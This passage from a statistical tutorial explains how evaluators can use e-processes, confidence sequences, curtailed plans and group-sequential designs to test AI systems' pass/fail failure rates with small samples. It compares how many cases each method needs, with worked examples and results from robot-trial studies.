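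The evaluator can also estimate p1 from earlier cases and update it before each bet. The proof above only requires each multiplier to average at most 1 given the past, so p1 can depend on all earlier cases, though not on the case the evaluator is betting on. The failure rate observed so far is a risky estimate because, if the first case is a failure, the estimate is 100% and a clean second case would reduce the evidence to zero. A common remedy is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary clean case, so that the estimate is (failures + 1) / (cases + 2). If the estimate falls below 15%, the evaluator doesn't bet on the next case.

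The evaluator can divide the starting money among many values of p1, let each share grow separately and add up the results. The total is a weighted average of e-processes, which is itself an e-process as long as the evaluator fixes the shares beforehand. Each share can lose at most its starting amount, and the share whose p1 is nearest the true rate eventually makes up most of the total.

For the same six cases, the averaging method, one of the two flexible methods, spreads the money evenly over all rates from 15% to 100%.

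| Case | Result | Estimate before the case | Evidence, using the estimate | Evidence, averaging over p1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 50% | 3.33 | 3.83 |
| 2 | Clean | 67% | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| 3 | Failure | 50% | 4.36 | 5.06 |
| 4 | Clean | 60% | 2.05 | 2.35 |
| 5 | Failure | 50% | 6.83 | 7.99 |
| 6 | Failure | 57% | 26.0 | 30.6 |

Both reach 20 at the sixth case and finish with more evidence than the fixed bet, because four failures in six is well above 40%. The fixed bet is better when its guess is right. With 8 failures in 20 cases, the bet on 40% has evidence of 39, while the average over 15% to 100% has 12 and needs more cases to reach 20. An evaluator with a small budget and good information about the failure rate should use a fixed p1, and one who has little idea of the rate should use an average or an estimate.

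The estimating method is a simple case of *universal inference*, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan developed for much harder problems in *Universal Inference* (2019). In the basic version, the analyst splits the data in half, estimates the alternative from one half, and computes a likelihood ratio on the other. The numerator uses the estimated alternative, and the denominator uses whichever distribution in the null hypothesis fits the second half best. The best fit makes the denominator at least as large as the true null distribution would, so the ratio's average is at most 1 whichever distribution in the null hypothesis is true. The sequential version re-estimates the alternative before each observation instead of splitting the data.

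This works even for models for which no other valid test is known, such as tests of how many groups a mixed population contains. For ordinary problems it is somewhat less efficient. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) puts the loss at a factor of about 2 to 4 where the usual likelihood ratio test applies. Pass/fail data are simple enough that a sensible fixed bet can avoid most of that loss.

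It is not valid for an evaluator to run several bets side by side and report only the one that did best. Polson and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two bettors, one who always bets on heads and one who always bets on tails. After one toss, one of them has doubled their money, so the maximum is always 2, even though the coin is fair. The average of the two is 1, as it should be.

### Turning tests into a confidence sequence

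An evaluator often wants a range for the failure rate as well as a test of that rate against one limit. A 95% *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every case, and the probability that all the intervals contain the true rate is at least 95%. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true rate with that probability only at one sample size that the evaluator fixes in advance.

To construct the sequence, the evaluator runs an e-process for each possible failure rate r to test the hypothesis that p = r. When the e-process for a rate reaches 20, the evaluator removes that rate, and the remaining rates make up the interval. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever removing the true rate is at most 5%.

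One set of bets can serve for all the candidates. If the evaluator averages evenly over every p1 from 0% to 100%, the evidence against r after f failures and c clean cases is

[f! × c! / (f + c + 1)!] / [r^f × (1 − r)^c].

(Against a rate of exactly 15%, this gives the same numbers as the estimating method in the last table, because adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary clean case is equivalent to averaging evenly over all rates.)

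After the six cases in the example, four of which were failures, the confidence sequence gives an interval of 16% to 98%, compared with 22% to 96% for the exact fixed-sample interval. With 20 failures in 50 cases, the intervals are 21% to 62% and 26% to 55%. The confidence sequence's intervals are wider because they have to remain correct at every look, earlier or later. This lets the evaluator publish an interval after any case and replace it after the next one. All the intervals contain the true rate at once with 95% probability, so the evaluator can also keep only the rates that fall inside every interval so far.

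### What an e-value of 25 means

Evaluators who are used to other statistics can easily misread an e-value, because it resembles several of them.

Unlike an e-value, a *p-value* is stronger evidence the smaller it is. If the evaluator had fixed n = 6 in advance, four failures would give a p-value of 0.006 against a 15% limit. Its reciprocal is 170, but Shafer explains why this should not be compared with an e-value of 25. An evaluator could have multiplied their money by 170 only by betting everything on "four or more failures in six", and they would have had to know to choose that bet before seeing the data. Converting from e-values to p-values is valid, because the reciprocal of the highest evidence reached so far is a p-value that holds at any stopping time. Here it is 1/25.2 = 0.04.

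A p-value also depends on the plan for collecting data. Ramdas and Wang describe a scientist who wants to know whether a coin favours heads and is given a record of eight tosses, all heads except the third. The p-value is 0.035 if the person who collected the data planned to toss the coin eight times, and 0.078 if they planned to stop after five heads in a row. The scientist doesn't know the plan, so cannot tell which p-value is right. The e-value for a bet on 80% heads is 10.7 under either plan.

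A *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, where each probability may be an average over many rates. When the null hypothesis is a single rate, this is also an e-value, as in the averaging method above. The two differ when the null hypothesis is a range. A Bayesian might average the null hypothesis evenly over rates from 0% to 15% and the alternative evenly over 15% to 100%. For the six cases, this gives a Bayes factor of 144, compared with an e-value of 30.6. The Bayes factor is larger because its average for the null hypothesis includes rates such as 2%, which fit the data very badly, whereas the e-value uses only 15%, the rate in the null hypothesis that fits best. If the true rate is 15%, this Bayes factor averages 1.54 after a single case, above the maximum of 1 for an e-value, so rejecting at 20 would not have the 5%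 guarantee from Ville's inequality.

A *posterior probability*, the probability that a hypothesis is true given the data, also depends on the prior. Suppose that only two failure rates are possible, 15% and 40%, and that the evaluator initially considered 15% ten times as likely. Multiplying the odds by the e-value of 25.2 makes 40% about 2.5 times as likely as 15%, which gives the 40% rate a probability of 72%. An evaluator who started with even odds would give it 96%. The e-value is the same for both evaluators, and converting it into a probability requires a prior.

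### From Wald's test to safe anytime-valid inference

Abraham Wald introduced the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s, and his 1945 paper also applied sequential methods to comparing two success rates. His test uses the same running likelihood ratio but stops at either of two limits, one for rejecting the null hypothesis and one for accepting it. The limits depend on the error rates the evaluator permits, and are about 16 and 0.21 for a 5% chance of a false rejection and a 20% chance of missing a true rate of p1. The evaluator can reject at 16 instead of 20 because they have committed to accepting the null hypothesis if the ratio falls to 0.21, which ends some of the runs that would have led to a false rejection. If they continue past the lower limit, the 5% bound on false rejections is no longer guaranteed.

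Herbert Robbins and his colleagues, including Donald Darling, removed that commitment in the late 1960s by developing confidence sequences and "tests of power one". In a test of power one, the evaluator never has to accept the null hypothesis and can continue for as long as they like. If the null hypothesis is false, the test eventually rejects it with probability one.

According to Ramdas and colleagues, these ideas remained a small niche until around 2017, when several general methods appeared for null hypotheses that contain many distributions. Their review grouped this work under the name "safe anytime-valid inference". Evaluators of AI systems have since begun to use it to reduce the annotation they need. For example, *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses e-processes to reduce the number of labels needed to choose settings for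 a trained model, such as the confidence level below which it should defer to a person.

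## How many cases each method needs for a failure-rate claim

A fixed-sample test needs 59 cases with no failures to show that a system fails less than 5% of the time. With an e-process, the number depends on the bet, and cautious bets require more cases. In the next two parts, the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is 5% or more, so p0 = 0.05.

### Claiming a failure rate below 5%

The most aggressive bet sets p1 to 0%, staking everything on the next case being clean. Each clean case multiplies the evidence by 1/0.95 = 1.053, so the evidence after n clean cases is (1/0.95)^n. This reaches 20 when 0.95^n falls to 0.05, which is also the condition for the fixed-sample test, so both need 59 clean cases. The first failure permanently reduces the evidence to zero.

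Even so, this bet has an advantage over the fixed plan, because the evaluator doesn't have to commit to 59 cases in advance. They can claim a rate below 10% after 29 clean cases, below 5% after 59 and below 1% after 299, and the chance of making any false claim is at most 5%. As long as no case fails, being free to stop at any time doesn't weaken the claim. Once a case fails, the earlier claims still stand, but the evaluator can't make a stronger one. If the first failure comes at case 5, they are left with an upper bound of 53%.

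With a bet on p1 = 1%, the evaluator can still recover from failures. Each clean case multiplies the evidence by 0.99/0.95 = 1.042, and ln 20 / ln 1.042 is 72.6, so the evaluator needs 73 clean cases to reach the threshold of 20. A failure multiplies the evidence by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, which takes about 39 more clean cases to offset. Kaur usually sets p1 at half of p0. With that choice, a failure takes only about 27 clean cases to offset, but a run with no failures needs 116 clean cases.

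An evaluator with no particular rate in mind can spread the money evenly over all rates from 0% to 5%. After n clean cases, the evidence is then

20 × (1 − 0.95^(n+1)) / ((n + 1) × 0.95^n).

This is 19.5 after 87 clean cases and 20.3 after 88.

| Failures so far | Fixed-sample test | Everything on clean cases | Bet on 1% | Bet spread over 0% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 73 | 88 |
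| 1 | 93 | never | 113 | 134 |
| 2 | 124 | never | 153 | 174 |

The numbers count all cases, including the failures. Each row of the fixed-sample column is a separate plan. Each of the two columns on the right is a single test, in which the evaluator moves down a row whenever a case fails.

The e-process bets cost roughly a quarter and a half more than the fixed-sample test, and the proportions hold at other limits. Here is the number of clean cases each method needs, where the single-rate bet is always on one fifth of the limit:

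| Claim | Fixed-sample test, or everything on clean cases | Bet on one fifth of the limit | Bet spread from 0% to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 20% | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| p < 10% | 29 | 36 | 43 |
| p < 5% | 59 | 73 | 88 |
| p < 1% | 299 | 373 | 449 |

With 50 cases and no failures, all of these methods establish a rate below 10%, and none establishes a rate below 5%.

### The upper bound after 50 clean cases

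Instead of testing one limit, the evaluator can ask which failure rates the data rule out, with a separate bet against each candidate rate, as in a confidence sequence. After 50 clean cases, the 95% upper bounds are as follows:

| Method | Upper bound on p | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample, exact | 5.8% | one-sided |
| Everything on clean cases | 5.8% | one-sided |
| Bet on 1% | 6.8% | one-sided |
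| Bet spread from 0% to the candidate rate | 8.6% | one-sided |
| Fixed-sample, exact | 7.1% | two-sided |
| Confidence sequence averaging over all rates from 0% to 100% | 12.9% | two-sided |

The one-sided and two-sided figures answer different questions, so 12.9% should be compared with 7.1% and not with 5.8%.

The interval in the last row is much wider than the others because most of its bet is on rates such as 30% or 60%, which a clean run refutes within a few cases. After 50 clean cases, its evidence is 51 times smaller than it would be if the whole bet were on clean cases. Spreading the bet over 0% to 8.6% reduces the evidence by a factor of only 4.4. An evaluator who wants only an upper bound should therefore bet only on rates below each candidate. Averaging over all rates, as in the last row, makes sense when the evaluator doesn't know whether the system is good or bad and wants an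 interval that works in both cases.

### Average, maximum and planned numbers of cases

The figure of 73 cases assumes no failures, but a system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 52% chance of at least one failure in 73 cases. By the growth-rate formula from the previous section, the bet on 1% adds an average of 0.0247 per case to the logarithm of the evidence, so the evidence takes an average of ln 20 / 0.0247 ≈ 121 cases to reach 20. Allowing for the small overshoot past 20 raises the average to 122.

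Few runs are close to that average. When the true rate is 1%, the evaluator rejects after exactly 73 cases with probability 48%, after 113 with probability 24%, after 153 with probability 12%, and later in the remaining 16% of runs. With a budget of 122 cases, the average, the evaluator would reject only 72% of the time.

An e-process has three sample sizes that a fixed-sample test doesn't distinguish: the average number of cases it uses, the maximum the evaluator will annotate, and the number to plan for to reach a given power. Suppose the evaluator wants at least 80% power if the true failure rate is 1%. The smallest fixed-sample plan that achieves this has 124 cases and allows two failures. The e-process that bets on a 1% rate needs a budget of 153 cases.

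| If the true failure rate is 1% | Fixed plan | Bet on 1%, with a budget of 153 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cases annotated | 124 | 153 |
| Average cases annotated | 124 | 105 |
| Chance of establishing p < 5% | 87% | 84% |

The average of 105 assumes that the evaluator uses the whole budget in every run that doesn't reach 20. In both designs, the evaluator can stop after the third failure, because by then they can't make the claim within the budget. Stopping without a claim can't produce a false one, so it needs no statistical correction.

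These averages depend on the true failure rate being close to the rate bet on. If the true rate is 2%, the bet on 1% takes an average of 364 cases. At 2.5% the evidence stops growing, and at 3% it shrinks, even though a 3% failure rate meets the limit. This is a reason to choose p1 near the rate the team expects rather than the rate it hopes for.

### Claiming that accuracy is below 85%

Suppose instead that a developer says a system is at least 85% accurate, and an evaluator wants to show that it isn't. The threshold q = 0.85 gives p0 = 1 − q = 0.15, so the null hypothesis is "the failure rate is 15% or less". The table gives the average number of cases needed when the evaluator bets on the true failure rate, next to the size of the smallest fixed-sample test with at least 80% power. The lower end of each range is ln 20 divided by the growth rate. The upper end adds the largest possible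 overshoot, which is bigger here because each failure changes the evidence a lot.

| True accuracy | True failure rate | Average cases, e-process | Cases, fixed-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 65% | 5 to 7 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 9 to 12 | 10 |
| 70% | 30% | 42 to 51 | 48 |
| 75% | 25% | 89 to 104 | 101 |

Ten cases can therefore be enough to detect a system that is wrong half the time, and 50 are usually enough to detect one that is 70% accurate. Neither number is enough to reliably show that a system with 75% accuracy falls short of 85%.

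The row for 50% accuracy involves few enough cases to calculate exactly. The e-process rejects within seven cases in 53% of runs. To match the 83% power of the fixed test with 10 cases, it must be allowed up to 16 cases, 60% more, but it then uses 8.8 on average, 12% fewer. *Safe Testing* (2019) found similar proportions for a different problem, testing whether the mean of normally distributed data is zero when the true mean is half a standard deviation away. For 80% power, its e-value test needed 1.5 times as many observations as the classical t-test if the analyst read the result once at the end, and 0.9 times as many on average if the analyst stopped as soon as the evidence reached 20.

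*Safe Testing* also gives a rule for choosing p1 when the evaluator knows the n at which they will read the result. The most powerful bet uses the p1 whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from p0 equals ln(1/alpha) / n. For n = 50 and p0 = 0.15, this gives p1 = 28.6%, which is also the failure rate needed to reject, so at least 15 of the 50 cases must fail. No other fixed bet, and no average of such bets, rejects with 14 failures. The exact fixed-sample test rejects with 13.

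### Why it is cheap to show that a system is bad

Showing that a system's failure rate is below a limit takes fewer cases than showing that an equally distant rate is above it. With a 5% limit, one clean case can multiply the evidence that a system is below the limit by at most 1.053, while one failure can multiply the evidence that it is above by up to 20. But clean cases are so much more common that they more than make up for this difference. It takes 121 cases on average to show that a system with a 1% failure rate is below the 5% limit, and about 218 to show that one with a 9% failure rate is above it. With a 15% limit, it takes about 59 cases to show that a system with 95% accuracy meets the limit and at least 89 to show that one with 75% accuracy doesn't.

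Bad systems can be exposed with few cases because their failure rates can be far above the limit. With a 5% limit, this takes an average of 21 cases before overshoot if the true failure rate is 20%, and about four if it is 50%. A good system can be at most 5 points below the limit, and even a perfect one needs 59 cases to show that it meets it. A stricter limit leaves less room below it, so showing that a system is good takes more cases.

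The asymmetry between catching bad systems and certifying good ones disappears near the target. Catching a developer who narrowly misses it is about as hard as certifying one who narrowly meets it, and 50 cases are too few for either.

### What an unfinished e-process is worth

Suppose an evaluator tests the hospital's 10% limit by betting on a 30% failure rate. Each failure triples the evidence, and each clean case multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The annotation money runs out after 30 cases, seven of them failures, when the evidence is 3^7 × (0.7/0.9)^23 = 6.8.

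The e-value of 6.8 is below the rejection threshold of 20, and it corresponds to a p-value of 1/6.8 = 0.15. If the evaluator had planned for exactly 30 cases and looked once, the same data would have given an ordinary p-value of 0.026, which is a rejection. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) gives a similar example, an invented trial of a reading app with 100 pupils in each group. The p-value is 0.034, but the e-value is 2.2, which converts to a p-value of 0.46.

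The value of 6.8 is some evidence that the system exceeds the limit, since the data are 6.8 times as probable at a 30% failure rate as at 10%. A value below 1 wouldn't be good evidence that the system meets the limit, because an e-process also shrinks when the null hypothesis is false but the bet is poor, as it usually did with the earlier bet on 40% when the true rate was 20%.

To show that the system meets the limit, the evaluator has to test the opposite null hypothesis, "the failure rate is 10% or more". Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) likewise define accepting a null hypothesis as rejecting its flipped version in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, which compares control programs for robots using 10 to 60 trials. *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems* (2026) runs two e-processes in parallel, one against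 each hypothesis, and stops when either provides enough evidence. In the hospital example, the second e-process might bet on 2%. With seven failures in 30 cases it would stand at about 0.0001, which gives no support to the claim that the system meets the limit. If the true rate is very close to 10%, both e-processes can stay below 20 for a very long time. The evaluator should then report that the data don't settle the question.

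Testing can resume later from the e-value of 6.8, so the next batch only has to multiply it by about 3 to reach 20. One failure at case 31 would be enough, bringing it to 20.3. A second batch of 30 cases with seven failures would bring it to 46. With only five failures, that batch's own e-value would be 0.45, and the combined e-value would fall to 3.1.

The evaluator can also change the bet for the second batch, because p1 may depend on earlier cases. After seven failures in 30, they might lower it from 30% to the observed rate of 23%, but they must not recalculate the first 30 cases with the new bet.

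Reporting the e-value, the bet and the number of cases is therefore more useful than reporting "not significant", because a colleague who knows all three can continue the test from where the evaluator stopped.

### Is a fixed design always better if one can commit to it?

A sceptic can object that this flexibility is unnecessary for an evaluator disciplined enough to annotate 124 cases and look at the results only once. That evaluator should use the fixed-sample test, because it has more power with the same number of cases.

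An anytime-valid test read at case n is also a valid test at n, so it can't be more powerful than the best test for that n. In practice it is usually less powerful, and the gap can be large. Patra and Jha simulated a two-group study with a small true effect. At 200 people per group, a fixed-sample test detected the effect in 52% of studies, while e-processes with three different bets had by then detected it in 17% to 21%. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports 90% power for a fixed-sample test and 44% for a typical e-process with at most 510 observations.

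An evaluator has 50 pass/fail cases and wants to claim a failure rate below 10% for a system that actually fails 2% of the time. The fixed plan allows one failure and succeeds 74% of the time. Staking everything on clean cases requires the first 29 to be clean, which happens 56% of the time. Betting on a 2% failure rate requires the first 36 to be clean, which happens 48% of the time, and after one failure this bet can't reach the threshold of 20 within the 50 cases. Even the best bet on a single failure rate reaches only 13 when one of the 50 cases fails. Methods that build a deadline into the bet, such as those in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026), can recover part of the chance of success lost relative to the fixed plan.

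The objection is weaker when the evaluator pays for each case separately. As the comparisons above show, an e-process that is allowed more cases can match the power of a fixed plan and still use fewer on average when the claim is true. Ramdas and colleagues make the same point when they discuss the drawbacks of anytime validity. They concede that the fixed-sample test has more power at its own n and that confidence sequences tend to be 1.5 to 2 times as wide as ordinary intervals. But if the evaluator stops as soon as they can reject, the expected number of observations is about the same as the fixed n, or smaller. They also argue against judging e-processes by power, because they design them to accumulate evidence as fast as possible. These arguments won't satisfy an evaluator who has exactly 50 cases and must decide before more can be collected.

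A fixed plan also depends on a guess about the system's true failure rate, which the 124-case plan assumes is about 1%. If the rate is 2%, still well below the 5% limit, the plan fails to support the claim 45% of the time, and the evaluator cannot add to the 124 cases already annotated. Starting over with 124 new cases, and claiming success if either attempt works, would raise the chance of a false claim to almost 10%. With the bet on 1%, an evaluator who has three failures can continue to 193 cases, though that may well not be enough if the true rate is 2%.

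The commitment also fails if the evaluator looks at the results halfway and would have stopped for a striking result, even when the evaluator then continues to the planned n.

The choice therefore depends mostly on how the annotations arrive. If a clinician has already judged all 50 cases, stopping early saves nothing, and the fixed-sample test is better, provided the evaluator chose the limit and the test before seeing the verdicts. If the clinician judges one case at a time and could be asked for more next month, the e-process is worth the extra cases it needs. If the evaluator expects no failures, an e-process that bets everything on clean cases gives the same result as the fixed-sample test at every n, without having to fix n in advance.

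## What stopping at any time costs and how a planned maximum reduces the cost

In one example from the previous section, an e-process needed a budget of 153 cases to reach the power that a fixed plan reached with 124. In another, it needed 16 instead of 10. An e-process keeps its guarantee for any number of cases, but an evaluator who can pay for only 50 or 150 cases doesn't need the guarantee beyond that number, and a test that gives it up recovers most of the lost power.

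### How much power is at stake

The drop in power from 90% to 44% mentioned earlier comes from *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, by Holmes and Walker. They simulated 10,000 studies with normally distributed measurements, a true mean of 0.13 and a known standard deviation of 1, and tested whether the mean was above zero. The fixed-sample test used 500 measurements, and the e-process used up to 510. Their own sequential test, also with up to 510, had 91% power. They also say that existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice as many observations to match a fixed-sample test.

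*Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) reports a similar gap for 100 normal measurements with a true mean of 0.3. The fixed-sample test has 91% power, and a sequential likelihood ratio test that estimates the effect from the data as they arrive has 47%. A likelihood ratio test given the true effect in advance has 79%. In this example, 32 of the 44 percentage points of lost power come from having to estimate the effect, and only 12 from being able to stop at any time.

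The same is probably true of the 44% figure. The e-process that Holmes and Walker give in their supplement spreads its bet over a normal distribution of effects with a standard deviation of 1, so about 90% of the bet is on effects larger than 0.13 in either direction. They don't say outright that they used this e-process in the comparison. By the standard approximation for a random walk crossing a line, a bet on exactly 0.13 would reach 20 within 510 measurements about 80% of the time. It would need a maximum of about 720 measurements for 90% power, 44% more than the fixed-sample test, not double. With no maximum, it would use about 360 on average.

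These effects are also small for a 50-case evaluation. With a 10% limit on the failure rate, an effect of 0.13 standard deviations corresponds to a true rate of about 14%, and earlier sections showed that no method can detect a difference this small with 50 cases.

Neither paper removes the trade-off between stopping early and power at the end. For the test in their simulation, Holmes and Walker prove that any version of their method that can reject before case N has slightly less power than the fixed-sample test with the same N. Their test reaches 91% power because it has ten extra measurements. The dispute is about how much power must be lost, which depends on whether the evaluator sets a maximum number of cases in advance.

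### Following the planned test case by case

Koning and van Meer start from a fixed-sample test with N cases. After each case, the evaluator calculates the probability that this test will eventually reject, given the results so far and assuming the null hypothesis is true.

Take the plan from earlier sections that claims a failure rate below 5% after 59 clean cases. If the failure rate is exactly 5%, the next case is clean with probability 0.95, so after n clean cases the probability that the plan will succeed is

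0.95^(59 − n).

If the failure rate is 5%, the chance that all 59 planned cases are clean is 4.8% before the first case, 23% after 30 clean cases, 63% after 50 and 95% after 58. It reaches 100% at the 59th clean case and drops to zero at the first failure. Higher failure rates make clean cases less likely, so the calculation at 5% covers the whole null hypothesis that the rate is at least 5%.

Like an e-process, the number is valid at any stopping time because the current forecast equals the average of the possible forecasts after the next case. Dividing 0.95^(59 − n) by its starting value gives (1/0.95)^n, which is the e-process that bets everything on clean cases. The fixed 59-case plan is therefore the same test as that e-process.

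The sequential test gives the same verdict at case N as the fixed-sample test would, whatever the data, so it has the same power and Type I error. Before case N, the evaluator can look at the results as often as they like, and can stop and report the current number.

Early rejection isn't free even with a planned maximum, because the number reaches 100% only when the remaining cases can't change the verdict. In Koning and van Meer's example of a test with 100 measurements, it stays above 99.9% from the 78th onwards, but a sufficiently extreme last measurement could still reverse the result. The 59-case plan never allows an early pass, because any remaining case could fail. It saves annotation only when a case fails and the evaluator stops there.

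Koning and van Meer prove that the evaluator can treat the number between 0 and 100% as the significance level of a new test on new cases. They credit the idea to Müller and Schäfer's 2004 work on adaptive designs. Suppose an evaluator has 50 clean cases and worries that one of the last nine will fail. The current number is 63%, so they may replace the last nine cases with any test that has at most a 63% chance of passing a system that fails 5% of the time. A test of 26 new cases that allows one failure qualifies, because it would pass such a system 62.4% of the time. If the true failure rate is 1%, the switch raises the system's chance of passing the remaining cases from 91% to 97%, but uses 17 more cases than planned.

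The evaluator has to switch to a new test before the failure happens, because afterward the significance level left for that test is zero and it can never reject. Going past a planned maximum is limited in this way because a plan that ends in a yes or no leaves no evidence to build on after a no. By contrast, with one failure in 59 cases, the e-process that bets on a 1% failure rate still has evidence of 2.2, and 54 more cases without a failure would raise it to 20.

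Koning and van Meer also explain why e-processes perform poorly when the maximum number of cases is small. For independent observations, the likelihood ratio used in an e-process is what an evaluator would get by following the best fixed-sample test with a tiny significance level and an enormous N. An evaluator who uses an e-process with 50 cases is in effect following a plan for far more cases.

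### Stopping when the verdict is nearly certain

Waiting until rejection is certain wastes cases when the outcome is already clear. In 1982, Lan and colleagues proposed *stochastic curtailment*, which uses the conditional probability, under the null hypothesis, that the planned test will reject. The evaluator rejects as soon as this probability reaches a threshold below 100%. If the planned test has a Type I error of 2.5% and the threshold is 50%, then by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching the threshold under the null is at most 2.5% / 50% = 5%. To keep the overall error at 5%, the evaluator therefore has to plan a test stricter than 5%, and the stricter it is, the earlier they can stop.

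Holmes and Walker revive this method and extend it to tests where the conditional probability lacks the averaging property described above, such as the t-test. They simulate data under the null hypothesis and choose the threshold that gives a Type I error of exactly 5%. For a planned test at 4.75%, Ville's inequality gives a threshold of 95%, and simulation lowers it to 88%. A threshold found this way is valid only for the maximum used in the simulation.

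The choice of threshold controls how early the test stops. In their example with a maximum of 500 measurements, a test with a threshold of 95% stops after 384 on average and loses about half a percentage point of power. Lowering the threshold to 10% reduces the average to 244 and power to 82%. They also calculated that, to match a fixed sample of 50 with 90% power, their test needs a maximum of 51 cases and uses 41 on average. For a fixed sample of 10, it needs a maximum of 11 and uses 9 on average. The average saving is therefore about a fifth at 50 cases and only about one case at 10, assuming that the system is as far from the limit as the planner guessed.

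Pass/fail data are less smooth, so here is a design for claiming a failure rate below 5%. Start from a plan with 140 cases and at most two failures. A system that fails exactly 5% of the time passes it with probability 2.69%, so the evaluator can make the claim as soon as the conditional probability reaches 2.69/5, or 54%. This happens after

- 90 cases with no failures,
- 110 cases with one failure, or
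- 128 cases with two failures.

A third failure ends the test, and the evaluator never needs the last 12 cases of the original plan. The exact chance of a false claim is 4.9%. The table compares this design with the two from the previous section. As before, the averages count the whole budget for every run that doesn't end in a claim.

| If the true failure rate is 1% | Fixed plan | E-process betting on 1% | Curtailed plan |
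|---|---|---|---|
| Most cases annotated | 124 | 153 | 128 |
| Average cases annotated | 124 | 105 | 107 |
| Chance of establishing p < 5% | 87% | 84% | 87% |

The curtailed plan has the same power as the fixed plan. Its maximum is four cases larger, but it uses 17 fewer cases on average. The e-process has a larger maximum still, but it lets the evaluator continue after a third failure, which the other two plans do not.

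### Looking only a few times

Clinical trials have used planned maximums for decades, usually with a few interim analyses. A *group-sequential design* fixes the number of looks and sets a cutoff below 5% for each one, so that the overall Type I error stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock's 1977 version uses the same cutoff at every look, a two-sided p-value of about 1.6% for normal data and five equally spaced looks. In the same setting, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 version starts with a cutoff of about 0.0005% and relaxes it to about 4% at the last look.

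Pocock's design stops sooner when the effect is large, but its maximum sample is about 21% larger than the fixed sample at 90% power. O'Brien and Fleming's design needs a maximum only about 3% larger, though it rarely stops at the first look. Lan and DeMets later relaxed the fixed timetable of looks by specifying how much of the 5% false-positive allowance the evaluator may use by each point in the evaluation.

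In the first section, an evaluator who checked the ordinary p-value against a 10% limit after every ten cases had a Type I error of 7.8%. Following Pocock, the evaluator can lower the cutoff to 2.6% at every look. This raises the number of failures required by one at 20 cases and by one at 40, and lowers the exact Type I error to just under 5%.

| Cases annotated | Failures to reject, ordinary p-value | Failures to reject, five-look design | Failures to reject, e-process betting on 30% |
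|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 40 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of a false rejection | 7.8% | 5.0% | at most 5%, with no maximum |

At 50 cases, this design requires ten failures to reject, the same as the fixed-sample test. It therefore rejects whenever the fixed-sample test would, and sometimes when that test wouldn't. If the true failure rate is 30%, its power is 97%, compared with 96% for the fixed-sample test, and it uses 23 cases on average instead of 50. Looking early doesn't reduce power here because the fixed-sample test uses only half of the permitted 5% false-positive rate, and the early looks use the rest. Small pass/fail tests often leave part of the permitted rate unused, so an evaluator with a maximum of 50 cases should calculate the exact probabilities instead of using cutoffs for normal data.

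The e-process needs at least as many failures at every look. In exchange, its evaluator can check between looks and continue past 50.

Koning and van Meer's results also connect the group-sequential designs used in clinical trials with e-values. An e-value is a test outcome between 0 and 1 divided by alpha, so the conditional probability that a group-sequential design will reject, divided by 0.05, is an e-value. Suppose the budget runs out after 20 cases, five of them failures. If the true failure rate is 10%, the five-look design would go on to reject with probability 34%, which gives an e-value of 6.8. The e-process that bets on a 30% failure rate is at 5.6. A colleague who takes over could run any new test at the 34% level. For example, they could annotate ten new cases and reject if two or more fail, which has a 26% chance of happening if the true rate is 10%.

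### Evidence from robot trials

Robot researchers have compared these methods on small pass/fail samples, because a person has to spend time resetting the scene for each trial. Snyder and colleagues developed STEP, a capped test for comparing two control programs. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials per program, and STEP divides the permitted Type I error equally among those trials. At each trial, STEP uses optimisation to make the set of results that lead to rejection as large as possible without exceeding the error allowed so far. The calculation covers about 100 success rates that the two programs might share.

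Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with an e-process by Turner and Grünwald and with a capped test by Tze Leung Lai that relies on the normal approximation. Their benchmark was an "oracle", a sequential probability ratio test given the true success rates, which no real evaluator knows. In simulations with a maximum of 500 trials per program, all the sequential tests kept the Type I error within 5%, while an ordinary test recalculated after every trial exceeded 5%. The e-process left most of its permitted error unused, and its power was clearly lower when the programs' success rates differed by 10 percentage points. Lai's test did poorly when success rates were near 0% or 100%.

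They then took success rates observed in real and simulated robot tasks and generated 400 random sequences for each. The table gives the average number of trials per program before a decision. The first four rows use alpha = 0.05 and the last three use 0.01.

| Success rates | Maximum | E-process | Lai | STEP | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% and 92% | 50 | 21 | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| 56% and 92% | 500 | 21 | 32 | 28 | 15 |
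| 28% and 80% | 50 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 28% and 80% | 500 | 14 | 24 | 21 | 11 |
| 8% and 39% | 500 | 45 | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| 40% and 56% | 500 | 233 | 202 | 184 | 193 |
| 0% and 3% | 500 | 328 | 410 | 266 | 71 |

When the gap is large, the e-process is as good as STEP with a tight maximum and better than STEP with a loose one. A maximum of 500 allows STEP only 0.01% of Type I error per trial, so after 20 trials it has used 0.2% and needs very strong evidence to stop. With a maximum of 50, it has used 2% by then. A capped test is therefore efficient only if its maximum is near the number of trials the comparison needs. When the gap is small, STEP is clearly better, needing about 20% fewer trials than the e-process in the last two rows.

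The STEP paper's headline result is a reduction in trials of up to 32%. That figure compares STEP with Lai's test on the three simulated robot tasks in the last three rows, using the one sequence of results that the researchers recorded. On that sequence, STEP used 29% fewer trials than the e-process. The average savings over the random sequences are smaller, at 26% against Lai's test and 18% against the e-process, and are a better guide to what another evaluator should expect.

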